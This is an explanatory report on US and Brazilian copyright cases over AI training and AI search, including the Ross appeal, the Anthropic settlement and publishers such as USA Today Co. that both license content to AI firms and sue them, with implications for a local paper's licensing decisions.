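Judges so far disagree about whether to count harm to the market for AI training licenses. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the trial judge held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag, 2025). In June 2025, two judges in California refused to count lost fees for training licenses. In the *Times* case, the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA argue in an outside brief that training licenses are workable. Hendrix notes that this helps the publishers, even though the two groups don't ask for a particular outcome.

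### The main rulings so far

The Ross case has gone the furthest. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to train its legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters refused to license them to a competitor, so Ross bought memos that another company had written using the headnotes, according to the ABA Journal. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defense. He decided the first and fourth fair use factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross, according to Jenner & Block.

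The Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the result on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

Commentators drew very different conclusions from the decision. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The publishers can point out that Ross lost even though its tool never showed anyone a headnote. But Ross trained on Westlaw's material to compete directly with Westlaw, whereas ChatGPT also writes computer code and plans holidays. The judges saw the dispute as an "ordinary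 copyright case", and their decision doesn't bind Stein, who works under a different appeals court.

The two California rulings from June 2025 favored AI companies on training. Judge William Alsup decided that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors suing it had presented little evidence of harm. He thought other authors might win by showing that AI-written works would flood the market and reduce sales of their own books. The Justice Department calls this market dilution theory "deeply flawed".

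Dilution is a stronger argument for some kinds of publishing than for others. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can write more of them. General advice, such as how to clean a cast-iron pan, is much easier to replace than the Gazette's news, because a model trained on the paper's archive can't do the reporting needed to explain why the bridge closed.

Courts have said less about AI search. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York let publishers proceed with a suit against the AI company Cohere, including the claim that its summaries stood in for their articles. More recently, according to Tobitt, a judge refused to dismiss a case against Perplexity, finding it plausible that the company had conspired to get around access controls and take Reddit's material through outside scrapers. Both rulings allow the cases to continue but don't establish that the AI companies broke the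 law.

The Perplexity ruling could still affect prices soon. Many AI builders buy page text from scraping companies and may assume that only the seller can be held liable. If the buyer can also be liable, scraped text becomes more expensive in practice, and a licensed copy of the Gazette's article becomes cheaper by comparison.

### The $1.5 billion settlement with authors

Anthropic agreed to the largest payment, $1.5 billion, in a case it had partly won. Judge Alsup allowed it to train on books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from millions of books downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies and settled, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. *Justiça aprova acordo de US$ 1,5 bilhão da Anthropic por direitos autorais* (Moraes, 2026) reports that the settlement covers about 500,000 books, so the payment is about $3,000 per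 book before lawyers' fees.

The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a training license, because Anthropic was paying for obtaining pirated copies of the books. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have bought a used copy of each book for a few dollars, scanned it and trained on it without paying the author. The settlement gives AI companies a strong reason to avoid pirated copies but a much weaker one to buy licenses.

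Anthropic had downloaded around 7 million copies of books, but the settlement covered fewer books because many copies were duplicates and it left out books whose owners hadn't registered them in time. If the Gazette has never registered its articles, it might get nothing from a similar settlement over news.

Paywalls could matter in news cases the way pirate sites did here. Most newspapers put at least some articles on the open web, where a crawler can read them without bypassing a paywall. If the publishers can prove that OpenAI got around the *Times*'s paywall to collect training data, they might win on that point even if Stein finds that the training itself was fair use.

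### How each outcome would change prices

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) says a win for the *Times* could upend the AI industry's business models, while a loss would badly hurt publishers. Judge Stein could also rule differently on training than on grounding, and the effect on Microsoft's marketplace would then be quite different.

| What courts decide | Licenses for training | Licenses for grounding |
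|---|---|---|
| Both uses are fair | Price falls to the value of clean, convenient text | Price falls to the value of speed and paywalled articles |
| Only training is fair | Price falls | Price rises |
| Only grounding is fair | Price rises, unless models can do without news | Price falls |
| Neither use is fair | Price rises, with the same exception | Price rises |

The outcome in the second row would suit the marketplace best. It also matches Wikimedia's position and fits the Justice Department's reservation about outputs. The law could plausibly end up there, but publishers cannot count on that happening soon. They asked for summary judgment only on training, so the most they can probably expect on grounding for now is that their claims go to trial.

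Even if publishers lost completely in court, the price of a license wouldn't fall to zero. Anthropic apparently bought AP's election data while believing that fair use covered its use of articles, and fair use doesn't require the Gazette to hand over its paywalled content. A loss would most hurt publishers whose work is free to read and easy to replace.

### Publishers that sell and sue

If licensing were replacing litigation, publishers that had found buyers should have stopped suing. Several large ones are doing both.

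| Publisher | Sells content to | Has sued |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| USA Today Co. | Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple | OpenAI |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Brave |
| CNN | Google | Perplexity |
| Folha | Google, OpenAI | OpenAI (settled) |

USA Today Co. is the clearest example, because it helped design Microsoft's marketplace and sells through it. On October 8, 2026, it and 13 affiliated newspaper companies sued OpenAI, but not Microsoft, in New York. The suit covers 19 publications, including Louisville's *Courier Journal* (Goodman and Sonka, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*, 2026).

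The complaint covers the use of articles in both training and answers. The company alleges that WebText, one of OpenAI's early data sets, contained 83,266 entries from usatoday.com. It also submitted examples in which it says GPT-5.6 fetched and reproduced articles from *The Indianapolis Star*, the *Detroit Free Press* and other papers, according to PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026). It accuses OpenAI of training its models to summarize articles instead of linking to them. OpenAI hadn't responded in court by mid-October.

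USA Today Co.'s suit against OpenAI cites a Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct but doesn't name Microsoft as a defendant, probably because Microsoft pays the publisher and OpenAI doesn't. The publisher's contract with Microsoft may also include a promise not to sue, but the terms aren't public. Its marketplace income could help its case, because the publisher can show the court that another AI company buys the same kind of access that OpenAI is accused of taking.

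Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, shortly after announcing a separate deal with Google. Christofoletti (2026), in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?*, describes the OpenAI agreement, which also includes the internet company UOL, as supplying journalism for training. Executives on both sides said the agreement would make ChatGPT's answers more reliable.

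The settlement is decent evidence that a lawsuit can lead to a license, but it doesn't show that the lawsuit raised the price, because neither the sum nor any earlier offer seems to be public. It is also a weak guide to the American cases. Brazilian law has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general fair use doctrine, so OpenAI may have had a weaker defense there.

Most of these publishers sell licenses to AI companies that will pay and sue some of those that won't, as parts of the same plan. The lawsuits make a license more valuable, and publishers can use their licenses as evidence of a market. This strategy works better for a company with lawyers and a registered archive than for the Gazette, which would probably need to join a group.

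In June 2026, a large group of local publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bryant (2026) in *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition*. *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* sued the same two companies in September. Wikihow and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil have also sued OpenAI, bringing the number of publisher cases to more than a dozen, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*.

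Microsoft's marketplace has not protected the company from new lawsuits, and was never likely to, because it pays members for future use while the suits mostly seek damages for past copying. Before joining, the Gazette should check whether the contract would make it give up its own claims for past copying, which could be worth more than several years of usage fees.
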